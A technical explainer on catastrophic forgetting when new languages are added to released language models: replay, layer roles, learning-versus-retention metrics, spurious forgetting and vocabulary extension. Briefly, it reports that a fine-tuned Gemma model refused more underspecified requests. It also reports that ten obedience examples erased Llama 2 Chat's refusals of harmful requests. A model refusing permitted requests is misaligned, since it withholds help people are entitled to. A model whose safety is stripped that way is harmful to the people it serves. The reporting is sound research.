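# Catastrophic forgetting when new languages are added to a trained model without its original training data

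## What it means to add a language to a released model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it works best in the languages that were common in its training text. Once a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes), anyone with enough computing power can train it further on text in another language. The model usually improves in that language but tends to get worse at the languages and tasks it handled before. This loss is sometimes drastic, and researchers then call it catastrophic forgetting. The standard remedy is to mix some of the original training text into the new text, but most developers don't release their training text.

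### Tokens, training and released models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a model turns tokens into a prediction. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama 2 and 80 in the largest. Each layer adds a correction to each vector, based on that token and the ones before it. After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix that has one row, called an output embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

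Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a high probability. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of how language models can keep learning, write the loss that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $T$ is the length of the passage and $w_t$ is its $t$-th token. The formula covers only the text in front of the model. If that text is all Swahili, a weight change that makes Swahili more predictable lowers the loss, and the loss does not register what the same change did to Spanish.

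Pretraining produces a base model, which can only continue a text. Further training on instructions with good responses, and then on human preferences, turns it into an instruct model that answers requests. Developers often release both. People who add a language mostly start from the base model because they have only raw text. Owodunni and Kumar (2025) point out in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* that instruction data is scarce or absent for most languages other than English.

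Retraining from scratch with the new language included would avoid catastrophic forgetting, but repeating a run of trillions of tokens to add about a billion is unattractive. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, about 90% of them English. German made up 0.17%, or 3.4 billion tokens. When Owodunni and Kumar gathered all the Swahili in FineWeb 2, a public collection of web text, they had about 1.2 billion tokens. An outsider without the original data could not repeat the full training run anyway. Continued pretraining instead starts from the released weights and runs the same next-token training on the new text alone. The model can also build on what it has already learned from related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese when the new language is Galician.

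### The problem stated formally

Owodunni and Kumar define the problem precisely. A released model $\theta_N$ supports $N > 1 $ languages, called the old languages. The developer has text in $n$ new languages but none of the original data, and wants a model $\theta_{N+n}$ that supports all $N+n$. Success depends on learning, which is the improvement in the new languages, and retention, which is how much of its earlier performance the model keeps in the old ones. Text in $n'$ further languages may become available later, and the developer would then have to add them to a model that has already been changed once.

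The set of languages a model "supports" is less clearly defined than the notation suggests. Meta lists eight supported languages for Llama 3.1, while the number for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 is not public. A language can also count as new even if the model's original training data included some of it. Before any additional training on Galician, Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.6% in that language on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 51.3% in Spanish.

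Owodunni and Kumar trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on Swahili and tested it on XCOPA, a commonsense test with two options per question. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 66.8% in Swahili, but fell from 81.4% to 57.4% in Spanish and from 87.0% to 72.0% in English. When they trained on Urdu instead, Spanish accuracy fell to 50.2%, about what guessing would give.

### Why a network forgets

The effect was known before language models. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reviews the first decade of work on it and credits its discovery to McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990). McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve one until it knew them all, then trained it on the 17 that involve two. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by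 the fifteenth. By contrast, people forget old word pairs gradually when they learn conflicting new ones.

A network forgets because it has one set of weights, and every fact it has learned is spread across many of them. Sharing weights lets it generalise from one case to the next, but it also means that no weights are reserved for the ones table, so training on the twos changes weights that the ones depended on. French describes this as a move from one point in the space of possible weights to another, with no guarantee that the new point still works for the old facts. Even a short move can badly damage the network's recall of those facts.

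Some early results were more hopeful. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn it very quickly, so a score of zero does not prove that the knowledge is gone, though later work found cases of deeper loss. McRae and Hetherington reported that in domains with a lot of regular structure, interference disappeared if the network had first trained on a broad sample of the domain. The Llama 3.1 results show that such training is not enough to prevent interference between languages, even though language seems to have this kind of structure and a released model has trained on an enormous sample of it. The results do fit a weaker version of the idea, because training on Galician, a close relative of Spanish, left Spanish at 70.2% on XCOPA, well above its score after training on Swahili or Urdu.

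*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) brought the question into modern deep learning. In their account, forgetting happens because training on task B changes weights that task A depends on. If the training data mixes both tasks, the network does not forget, since each update has to work for both. They argued that mixing might be avoidable because a large network can reach the same performance with many different settings of its weights, so a good solution for B probably exists close to the solution for A. The difficulty is getting training to find that solution. In their tests on handwritten digits, holding every weight near its old value protected the old task but left too little freedom to learn the new one. Holding weights more tightly the more important they were estimated to be for the old task let the network do both.

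Mixing old training examples into the new training is called replay, or rehearsal in the older papers. In 1995 Robins proposed a substitute for when the old examples no longer exist. He fed the trained network random inputs, recorded its outputs, and replayed those pairs, which he called pseudopatterns. They approximate what the network had learned. French concluded that pseudopatterns greatly reduce forgetting but do not work as well as the real examples.

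### Why the original data is missing

Robins's question now comes up often, because models are usually released as weights and little else. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* says that most so-called open-source models have public weights but keep their datasets and training process private. Owodunni and Kumar include Google's Gemma 3, from 2025, among the recent models released without their pretraining data.

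*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average developer's transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the areas where companies disclose least. Publishing weights is associated with somewhat more openness but does not guarantee it. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the five developers that publish weights outscore the eight that do not, yet prominent ones such as Alibaba remain opaque. The index also finds that companies disclose little about copyright, licences and personal information in their data, which may be part of why they withhold the data.

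Some models are released with their original training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with what Ai2 (2025) calls a transparent pipeline from data to deployment. Its pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, holds about 9.3 trillion tokens, according to Willison (2025). The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry names the datasets used for the base model of Olmo 3.1, a follow-up released in December 2025. Anyone adding a language to these models can replay the original data. Researchers could also use the models to measure how much worse a substitute for that data works.

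Replay has drawbacks even when the original data is available. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the number of stored examples must grow with the number of tasks. Owodunni and Kumar make the same objection about languages, because Gemma 3 covers more than 140 and replaying text in all of them would take a lot of compute.

### Three levels of access

Authors use "data-free" and "replay-free" for quite different situations, and two methods are only comparable if they assume the same resources.

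In the strictest case, model-only access, the developer has only the released weights and the new-language text, so any information about the old languages must come from the model. Self-generated replay works here because the developer samples text from the model before changing it, then trains on those samples together with the new-language text. The method derives closely from Robins's pseudopatterns.

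With public-text access, the developer can also collect text that resembles the original data, such as web pages and encyclopedia articles in the old languages, and use it for substitute replay. An outsider can only guess how close the resemblance is.

Sample access means having a small amount of the original data, which can be enough to prevent most forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Ibrahim and co-authors on models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters. Keeping a small buffer of original tokens and raising the learning rate again at the start of the new training kept the loss on the original distribution close to negligible.

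A method's label does not always show which level of access to old data it needs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replay no old data in their digit experiments, but they estimate how important each weight is to the old task, and the natural way to do that is with old-task data. Owodunni and Kumar train on no old-language text, but they chose which layers to train by comparing benchmark scores, and tuning the trade-off between learning and forgetting requires some test material in the old languages. This material is harder to get for a small language than for Spanish.

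### What the early, middle and late layers do

Several studies suggest that knowledge of a language and general ability sit in roughly separate parts of the network. If so, a developer could train the first part and leave the second alone.

Wendler and colleagues studied Llama 2 as it translated single words, for instance from French into Chinese. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the vector at a middle layer to show what word the model would produce if it stopped there. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the first 40 gave close to random guesses. From layer 41 to layer 70, the most probable word was the correct answer in English, such as "flower" when the answer was the Chinese word for flower. The Chinese word became the most probable only in the last ten layers.

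Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model's middle layers work with concepts, which lie closer to English words because the training text was mostly English. They prefer this explanation to the idea that the model translates into English and back, because most of what the middle-layer vectors contain points in directions that barely affect the choice of the next token, and the lens cannot detect that part. Their tasks were simple, and nearly all the evidence comes from one model family.

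Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, tested how a model performs when its language-specific neurons are switched off. They classed a neuron (a single row or column of a weight matrix) as specific to a language if setting it to zero noticeably changed its layer's output on every sample document in that language. In Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama 2, they switched off these neurons, about 0.13% of the total, and the average summarisation score across French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 26.6 to 0.37. Switching off the same number of random neurons had no effect.

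So a few weights matter enormously to particular languages, but the same paper is less clear about where they sit. On a reading test with the model Mistral, switching off language-specific neurons in the early layers lowered scores by 7.4 points in the other languages and only 0.9 in English, as the theory predicts. Switching them off in the middle layers lowered scores by 8.7 points in the other languages and 3.9 in English, so those layers are hardly language-neutral. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the model reasons in English in its middle layers while drawing on factual knowledge held in many languages. Switching off the late-layer neurons alone lowered Mistral's summarisation score in the other languages by only 1.5 points, which is weak evidence that those neurons have a special role in generating text.

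Other groups have looked for the same pattern by different means:

| Study | Models | Where language-specific processing appears |
|---|---|---|
| Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* | Several, six languages | Neurons mainly in the first and last few layers |
| Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* | Small models trained for the study; Llama 3.2 1B | Early and late layers, with shared features in the middle |
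| *CLaS-Bench* (2026) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Later layers; early ones look language-neutral |
| Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* | Llama 3.2 1B | Every layer |

As a control, Harrasse and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English. Its middle layers still formed representations shared across the languages, so the sharing does not depend on English being dominant. Their 4-layer models did not show this sharing.

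The sharpest challenge to the idea of middle layers shared across languages comes from Martins and Dunn, who trained a simple classifier to name the language of a sentence from its average vector at each layer. Across about 200 languages, it scored 0.91 (out of 1) at the first layer and never below 0.88. Harrasse and colleagues found shared middle layers in the same model, but both results can be true because the studies tested different things. Martins and Dunn tested whether the language can be identified from a layer, while Harrasse and colleagues tested whether individual features in that layer respond to several languages. A classifier can also pick up information that the model makes little use of. *CLaS-Bench* is harder to reconcile with the other studies because it disagrees about the early layers, which a developer might choose to train.

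The division of labour is therefore a matter of degree, and probably varies between models. Owodunni and Kumar still built a training method on it using LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction added to them. They put corrections only in the first ten and last two of Llama 3.1's 32 layers. This leaves layers 24 to 28 unchanged, where *CLaS-Bench* found that language-specific neurons cluster in the instruct version of the model. Whether the method works is therefore a separate question from whether the division of labour it assumes is accurate.

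## Measuring what the model learns and loses

A developer can only judge what training did by taking the same measurements before and after it. The cheapest is the loss on held-out text, which the developer keeps out of the training set. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, define both learning and forgetting this way:

$$\text{learning} = L_{\text{before}}(\text{new}) - L_{\text{after}}(\text{new})$$

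$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{d \in \mathcal{E}}\left[L_{\text{after}}(d) - L_{\text{before}}(d)\right]$$

$L$ is the average loss per token, in units called nats, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of old kinds of text, such as English, Spanish and code. Suppose a developer adds Korean to a model that supports English, Spanish and Japanese, and gets these losses:

| Held-out text | Before | After | Change |
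|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 2.90 | 2.10 | −0.80 |
| English | 2.00 | 2.10 | +0.10 |
| Spanish | 2.20 | 2.25 | +0.05 |
| Japanese | 2.30 | 3.05 | +0.75 |

Learning is 0.80 and forgetting is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.30. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so an average rise of 0.30 in loss multiplies perplexity by 1.35. This average understates the damage to Japanese, where perplexity has more than doubled, from about 10 to 21.

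Forgetting varies a lot between models. Han and colleagues trained eight models on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay and measured forgetting on English and code. It was 0.10 nats for Pythia 12B, 0.63 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 1.14 for OLMo 2 1B, whose perplexity on English and code roughly tripled.

A plain average also lets gains cancel losses. If Spanish in the example had improved by 0.50, average forgetting would be 0.12, even though Japanese would be just as damaged. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting any improvement as zero before averaging, which would give 0.28.

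Loss has other weaknesses as a measure. Losses can be compared only if the vocabulary stays the same, because a different vocabulary splits the same passage into a different number of tokens. Loss can also rise when the model has forgotten nothing. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model predicts the first tokens of a passage before there is enough context to identify the kind of text, and training on something new changes those predictions. The paper's experiments avoid this by starting every sequence with a marker for its source. Someone testing a released model could instead exclude the first few dozen tokens of each passage from the loss.

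A model can lose abilities even when its loss rises only slightly. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B on German. When replay made up 32% of the training text, it removed 95% of the forgetting measured by loss but only 64% of the drop in benchmark accuracy, cutting that drop from 10.8 points to 3.9. Qwen's original data is not public, so they used Nvidia's training data both for replay and for measuring the loss. Some of the improvement in loss could therefore come from the model learning Nvidia's text rather than keeping its own abilities. The same mismatch can appear when measuring what a model learns, as some Basque models had similar perplexity but different task scores.

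### Plotting learning against retention

Learning and retention need to be judged together, because a model that gets no further training retains everything and learns nothing. Researchers usually plot each trained model as a point, with learning on one axis and retention on the other. In the German experiment, the model trained without replay ended with a loss of 1.793 on German and forgetting of 0.419. The model trained with 32% replay ended with a German loss of 1.807 and forgetting of 0.019, so it learned German almost as well and forgot far less.

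Repeating the training with different proportions of replay data traces a frontier, the best retention available at each level of learning. A new method is an improvement only if it lies beyond that frontier. Training less also reduces forgetting, but it only moves the model along the frontier, since the model also learns less. A paper that reports only retention can therefore make a weak method look good.

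Small differences between results may be due to chance. Han and colleagues tested one remedy six times on a small Pythia model, changing only the random seed, and it removed between 4.6% and 46.6% of the forgetting.

A plot with one point per model still averages over all the old languages. With 30 of them, the Japanese collapse in the example would add just 0.025 to the average. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) instead plot each language pair as a dot, with its score before training on the horizontal axis and its score afterwards on the vertical axis. Unchanged pairs lie on the diagonal, and a collapsed pair is visible far below it.

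Averages can also hide losses within a single test. A model that loses a tenth of its correct answers and gains as many new ones keeps the same score, although learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right.

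### Which abilities to test

The tests should cover every old language, and abilities that have no obvious connection with language:

| Ability | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Each old language | Loss on held-out text, plus reading and knowledge questions (Belebele, multilingual MMLU) |
| Translation | From and into each old language (FLORES) |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | The same questions with no worked examples and with several |
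| Instruction following | Requests with constraints that a program can check (IFEval) |
| Safety | Harmful requests the model should refuse (HarmBench), plus harmless ones it should answer |
| Code | Short programs that must pass tests (HumanEval, MBPP) |
| Mixing languages in replies | A language identifier run on every reply |

Instruction following and safety matter mainly for instruct models.

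Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) show in *CapTrack* how much a short list of tests can miss. They further trained seven instruct models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on legal or medical data, then ran 28 benchmarks. They sort the results into what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. They report each score as a percentage change from the original model and count a fall of more than 20% as catastrophic.

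After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its multilingual score fell 16.4%. A developer who ran only the first two tests, which are the usual ones, would have missed this loss.

The damage depended on the model family and on the kind of training. Training on instructions with model responses lowered multilingual scores by up to 29.4% for Llama but barely changed Gemma's. However, Gemma's knowledge and skills score fell 11.3%, mostly in maths and code, and it became 54.9% less likely to attempt requests with missing details, more often refusing them instead. Instruction following fell 13.5% in Llama but only about 2% in Qwen. Training on preferences between responses did less harm overall, though it made Llama 7.1% less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Larger models were not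 consistently less affected.

None of these models was learning a new language, so the losses may differ in size for models that are. The results still support testing a wide range of abilities, because nobody would have guessed from the training data which ones would suffer in which model family.

### What makes translation collapse

Liu and Niehues set out to explain why some earlier translation studies reported nearly total forgetting while others reported gains in languages outside the training data. They trained models with 0.2 to 8 billion parameters on translations to and from English. One dataset had 117,000 sentence pairs in five languages, and the other had 54 million pairs in Javanese, Malay and Tagalog. They then tested translation directions missing from the training data, including those between two languages that had each been paired only with English.

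Most models forgot little when trained on the small dataset. Forgetting was much worse with the large one, and the scores of M2M-124, a family of dedicated translation models, fell close to zero in some directions. The two datasets also differ in quality, so Liu and Niehues repeated the test with samples of the larger one. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, scores changed little. With 120,000, scores for some languages began to fall, and with 1.2 million the forgetting was severe. Bigger models in the same family forgot less, which suggests that forgetting depends on the amount of new data relative to the size of the model.

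Han and colleagues saw something similar with raw Korean text. Their 12-billion-parameter model seemed to forget very little after 40 million tokens of training, but its forgetting rose from 0.044 to 0.076 nats when they extended training to 160 million. A large model that forgets little in a short trial run may therefore forget more in the full one.

Some of the apparent loss in translation ability came from the model answering in the wrong language. After training on the small dataset, Llama 3 8B's score on COMET, a measure of translation quality, fell from 63.8 to 57.2 on pairs of non-English languages. The share of its outputs in the requested language fell from 85.1% to 22.1%. Every training example had English on one side, so the model had probably learned to answer German input in English. When Liu and Niehues wrote the instructions in the target language instead of English, 82.0%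 of outputs were in the right language and the COMET score rose to 70.9, higher than before this training.

They also conclude that following instructions protects old languages more than the model's architecture does. M2M-124 picks its output language from a special token, while Qwen follows a written instruction. To isolate the effect of instructions, they trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B both ways and tested translation into Indonesian, which was not in the training data. The COMET score rose from 64.0 to 65.3 with instructions and fell to 60.9 with tokens. But BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, fell from 8.0 to 6.8 with instructions and to 5.2 with tokens, so whether the model trained with instructions forgot anything depends on the measure.

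This supports the narrower claim that written instructions are a better way to name the target language during translation training, at least in one small model. It does not compare models that follow instructions well with models that follow them badly. Raw text for continued pretraining contains no such instructions, so the finding about data and model size is more useful for adding a language.

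### Lost knowledge and unexpressed knowledge

The wrong-language outputs raise a general problem in interpreting low scores. The model may have lost an ability, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) calls the second case spurious forgetting.

Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with details such as a birthday, university and employer, and trained a small model on statements about half of them. They taught it to answer questions about those people, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, they took the model after this drop, retrained it briefly on questions about half of the original group, and tested it on the other half.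 Retraining could not have taught it those answers, yet accuracy returned to nearly 100%. At the end of the new training, the same procedure raised accuracy to 96%.

The second example concerns safety. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that taught it to be absolutely obedient cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals of harmful requests raised the score back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence because the score only measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, so a model that had merely learned to refuse everything would do equally well.

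Learning facts about invented people may also be an unusually easy case. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that when a pretrained model learned new facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts were about real entities, recall kept falling. Text in a new language is full of real people and places, so a developer should not count on old knowledge coming back by itself.

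Both kinds of forgetting can happen in the same run. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French, then continued with English only. Well before the hundredth step, the model had almost stopped writing French, but it could still use a French passage to predict the English that followed. It also recovered French immediately when French text returned. After about a hundred steps, its internal representations of French began to decay and relearning became much slower. English and Turkish gave a similar result.

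The hundred-step figure is specific to that small model. In a related experiment on an artificial grammar, the time before outputs changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time before representations decayed was inversely proportional to its square. If that held for real languages, halving the learning rate would make outputs take twice as long to change and representations four times as long to decay.

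A tester can use several checks to tell the two apart:

- Name the language in the prompt and add a few worked examples. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised for code might answer a question about US presidents and then carry on into code, and that examples in the prompt helped.
- Give the model a passage in the old language and measure how well it predicts what comes next. If the loss there is still low, the model can still read the language even if it has stopped writing it.
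- Retrain it briefly on a little old-language text and test it on material that the text doesn't cover.

Retraining results need a comparison, since any model will learn something from new text. *Lost but not erased* (2026) makes one using speech models that had switched from one language to another. Models whose first language was German relearned it faster than models with a different first language learned it. A released model rarely has a perfect control, but training it for the same number of steps on a language it never supported gives a rough idea of how fast it would learn from scratch.

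If a short retraining restores the language, the developer may need only a small repair. Users still get the damaged model until it is repaired, so this spurious forgetting belongs in the reported results like any other loss.

### Traps in the scores

Scores near chance can make a total loss look partial. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a$, the share it really knows is

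$$a_{\text{true}} = \frac{k\,a - 1}{k - 1}$$

or zero if that is negative. When Owodunni and Kumar's Urdu training took Spanish from 81.4% to 50.2% on the two-option XCOPA, the share of questions the model really knew went from 63% to almost nothing. Swahili began only five points above chance on that test, so a tester could easily mistake its complete collapse for noise.

Guessing also distorts counts of questions that go from right to wrong. If two models guess at random on a two-option test, about a quarter of the questions will change this way even though no knowledge was lost. Harmon and colleagues subtract the number of changes expected from guessing. This correction is approximate because real models often favour one option over another.

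Translated tests can make a loss of reasoning look like a loss of language. Many of the multilingual questions in *Replay on Demand* are translated maths and reasoning problems, and Thede and colleagues conclude that part of the apparent multilingual forgetting was a loss of reasoning. Running the same questions in English helps to separate the two, because a similar fall in the English score suggests that reasoning has declined. Machine translation also adds errors and stilted phrasing, so a fluent model may lose points on a question that no native speaker would have written. Where possible, the tests should include questions that native speakers wrote in the language being tested.

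The tester also has to know which languages count as old. For a model like Qwen 2.5, whose full list is not public, a practical method is to run a broad multilingual test on the original model first and protect every language in which it scores clearly above chance. If a language has no suitable test, the tester can still measure the model's loss on clean text in that language, if any is available.

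## Checking the vocabulary before training

A developer who adds a language to a released model has to decide before training whether to keep the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary determines how much text fits into a training budget. It also affects forgetting, because some of the damage happens in the weights of tokens that rarely occur in the new text.

### How a tokenizer splits an unfamiliar script

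Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary from a large sample of text. It starts with the 256 possible bytes as tokens, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. To split a new text, the tokenizer breaks it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. Common English words become single tokens, while words in a script that was rare in the sample stay in many pieces. A letter in Devanagari or Bengali takes three bytes, so a piece can be smaller than a letter.

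Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, ran the same translated sentences through 14 tokenizers and counted tokens per word. Six of them gave these results:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | English | Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 200,019 | 1.23 | 2.32 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,000 | 1.28 | 3.13 |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | 1.24 | 3.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,815 | 1.23 | 4.29 |
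| Qwen 2.5 | 151,665 | 1.26 | 6.57 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 1.28 | 10.97 |

With Qwen 2.5, one billion training tokens cover about 150 million words of Nepali, compared with nearly 800 million of English. The model's context window also holds only a fifth as many words of Nepali as of English, and generating a Nepali sentence takes five times as many steps.

Vocabulary size is a poor guide to coverage, as Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 show, and so is the script. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet, had the highest token count relative to English under GPT-4o's tokenizer. Czech and Polish take 2.2 to 3.7 tokens per word in *Tokka-Bench* (2026), depending on the tokenizer. The extreme case in *The African Language Tax* (2026) is N'Ko, a West African script, at 10.87 tokens per word with GPT-4o's tokenizer. A developer can measure tokens per word in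 minutes on a sample of the new language, but *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) notes that people rarely test whether a tokenizer they reuse suits the new language.

It's less clear how much poor coverage hurts quality. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy for ten models in five subjects. More tokens per word went with lower accuracy in all 50 comparisons, though only 24 were statistically significant. Languages with little training data tend to have both more tokens per word and lower accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that a better tokenizer would raise accuracy. Poor coverage may partly explain Owodunni and Kumar's poor results in Urdu with Llama 3.1.

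### A limit that new tokens cannot remove

For some scripts, adding tokens to the vocabulary does very little. A BPE tokenizer usually cuts text into chunks, roughly one per word, before it applies any merges, and merges never cross between chunks. Many tokenizers inherited their cutting rule from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. Nepali, Hindi, Tamil and Thai write many of their vowels as marks attached to a consonant, and Unicode doesn't class these marks as letters, so the tokenizer cuts the word at each one. The word "Nepali" in Devanagari has six characters, three of them marks, and is cut into six chunks.

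Every chunk takes at least one token, so the number of chunks is the minimum number of tokens. Regmi and colleagues calculated a minimum of 4.67 tokens per word for Nepali under GPT-2's rule. Llama 3's looser version of the rule has a lower minimum. They then trained two tokenizers on the same text, one with the letters-only rule and one with a rule that also accepts marks. The first used 4.78 tokens per word and the second used 1.58. Raising the share of Nepali in the training text from 5% to 95% changed the first figure by 1.7% and the second by 33.9%.

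Of the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, 63.3% have a letters-only rule. A developer who adds whole Nepali words to one of these vocabularies without changing the rule mostly adds weights for tokens that the tokenizer can't produce. Changing the rule doesn't affect the chunks of English text, but it would change how the tokenizer splits Hindi, which may be one of the languages the model was originally trained on.

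### Extending the vocabulary

Translation researchers faced the problem of missing vocabulary before large language models were common. In *Towards Continual Learning for Multilingual Machine Translation via Vocabulary Substitution*, Garcia, Constant and colleagues (2021) started with a translation model that covered 24 languages and had a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. To add a language, they rebuilt the vocabulary from scratch on text that included the new language, and kept the embeddings of tokens that appeared in both the old and new versions. The new vocabulary kept between 93.5% and 95.4% of the tokens when they added one language, and 82.7% when they added four at once. A comparison vocabulary built from a single language kept only about half.

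Translation from Bengali into English scored 27.2 BLEU with the rebuilt vocabulary and 13.6 with the original, which could represent Bengali only as bytes. A model that included Bengali from the start scored 29.2. For Polish, whose script the original vocabulary already covered, the rebuilt vocabulary raised the score only from 26.2 to 27.5. Performance on the old languages barely dropped, but Garcia and colleagues also kept training on the old data, so this result is little evidence of how much performance would drop without that data.

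In *Efficiently Upgrading Multilingual Machine Translation Models to Support More Languages*, Sun, Elbayad and colleagues (2023) also mixed in the old data. They gave the weights copied from the old model a lower learning rate than the new weights, which slightly improved translation for the old languages, from 33.1 to 33.5 on a variant of BLEU.

Developers of large language models usually extend the vocabulary instead of rebuilding it. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, describe the standard steps:

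1. Train a separate tokenizer on text in the new language.
2. Take its most frequent tokens that the model's vocabulary lacks, often 10,000 of them.
3. Give each one a new row in the input matrix (the vectors the model looks up) and in the output matrix (the output embeddings).
4. Set each new row to the average of the rows for the old tokens that used to spell the same string.
5. Continue pretraining on the new language.

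In Llama 3.1 8B, each row of the two matrices has 4,096 numbers, so 10,000 new tokens add about 82 million weights. These weights are effectively untrained, because the averages in step 4 are only a rough starting point. They also complicate merging, because averaging two models requires matrices of the same shape with the same token in each row, and the extended model no longer matches the original. Yamaguchi and colleagues merged only the layers between the two matrices, then copied back the original weights for the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

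Step 2 can waste many of the new rows. Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, point out that a tokenizer applies its old merges first. If it already splits "information" into "inform" and "ation", it will never use new tokens for "infor" and "mation". When they added 32,000 tokens to Qwen 2.5 in the usual way, on average across 70 languages, 20.9% went unused in 10,000 documents. Continuing the original merging procedure on new-language text cut this to 7.0%.

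Purason and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 24 billion characters of text, half Estonian and half English, once with the original tokenizer and once with 16,000 little-used tokens replaced by Estonian ones. The new vocabulary shortened the text from 7.2 to 5.3 billion tokens and cut training time by 26%. Accuracy on an Estonian reading test was 48.7% with the new vocabulary and 52.9% with the original, a difference within the margin of error. The new vocabulary also made no visible difference to forgetting, since English reading accuracy fell from 74.2% to about 65% in both cases, even though half the text was English.

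Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025), in *PLLuM*, extended the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B, which reduced Polish from 4.27 to 3.30 tokens per word and left English unchanged. After training on 10 billion tokens, the extended model scored below models with the original vocabulary. But those models had trained on the whole corpus of about 180 billion tokens, so it's unclear whether the extension caused the lower score.

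Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) at Liquid AI, a company that makes models for phones and laptops, give the most detailed account of the drawbacks in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*. They expanded the vocabulary of an 8-billion-parameter model from 65,000 to 128,000 tokens. Measured in tokens, Hindi text became 2.4 times shorter and Thai text 4.0 times shorter. After the expansion but before any further training, the model's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 44.7 to 38.9.

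The old languages also lost accuracy, some much more than others. On a translated knowledge test, Arabic fell from 51.4% to 32.9%, Korean from 50.7% to 41.4%, and German only from 56.1% to 53.5%. These drops closely follow how much the new tokenizer shortened each language's text, which was by a factor of 1.40 for Arabic, 1.19 for Korean and 1.03 for German. The tokenizer had replaced familiar tokens with new ones in languages the model already knew. Someone who extends a vocabulary for Galician should therefore check how the new tokenizer splits Spanish.

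Smith and colleagues repaired the damage in two stages. They trained only the new rows for 600 billion tokens, then the whole model for 400 billion on a balanced multilingual mixture. Scores in the seven old languages they list ended within two points of the originals, and the Hindi score rose by 7.6 points. Few outsiders could pay to train on a trillion tokens, but much smaller extensions may need far less. Yamaguchi, Villavicencio and Aletras (2024), in *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs*, report competitive results from only 30,000 sentences.

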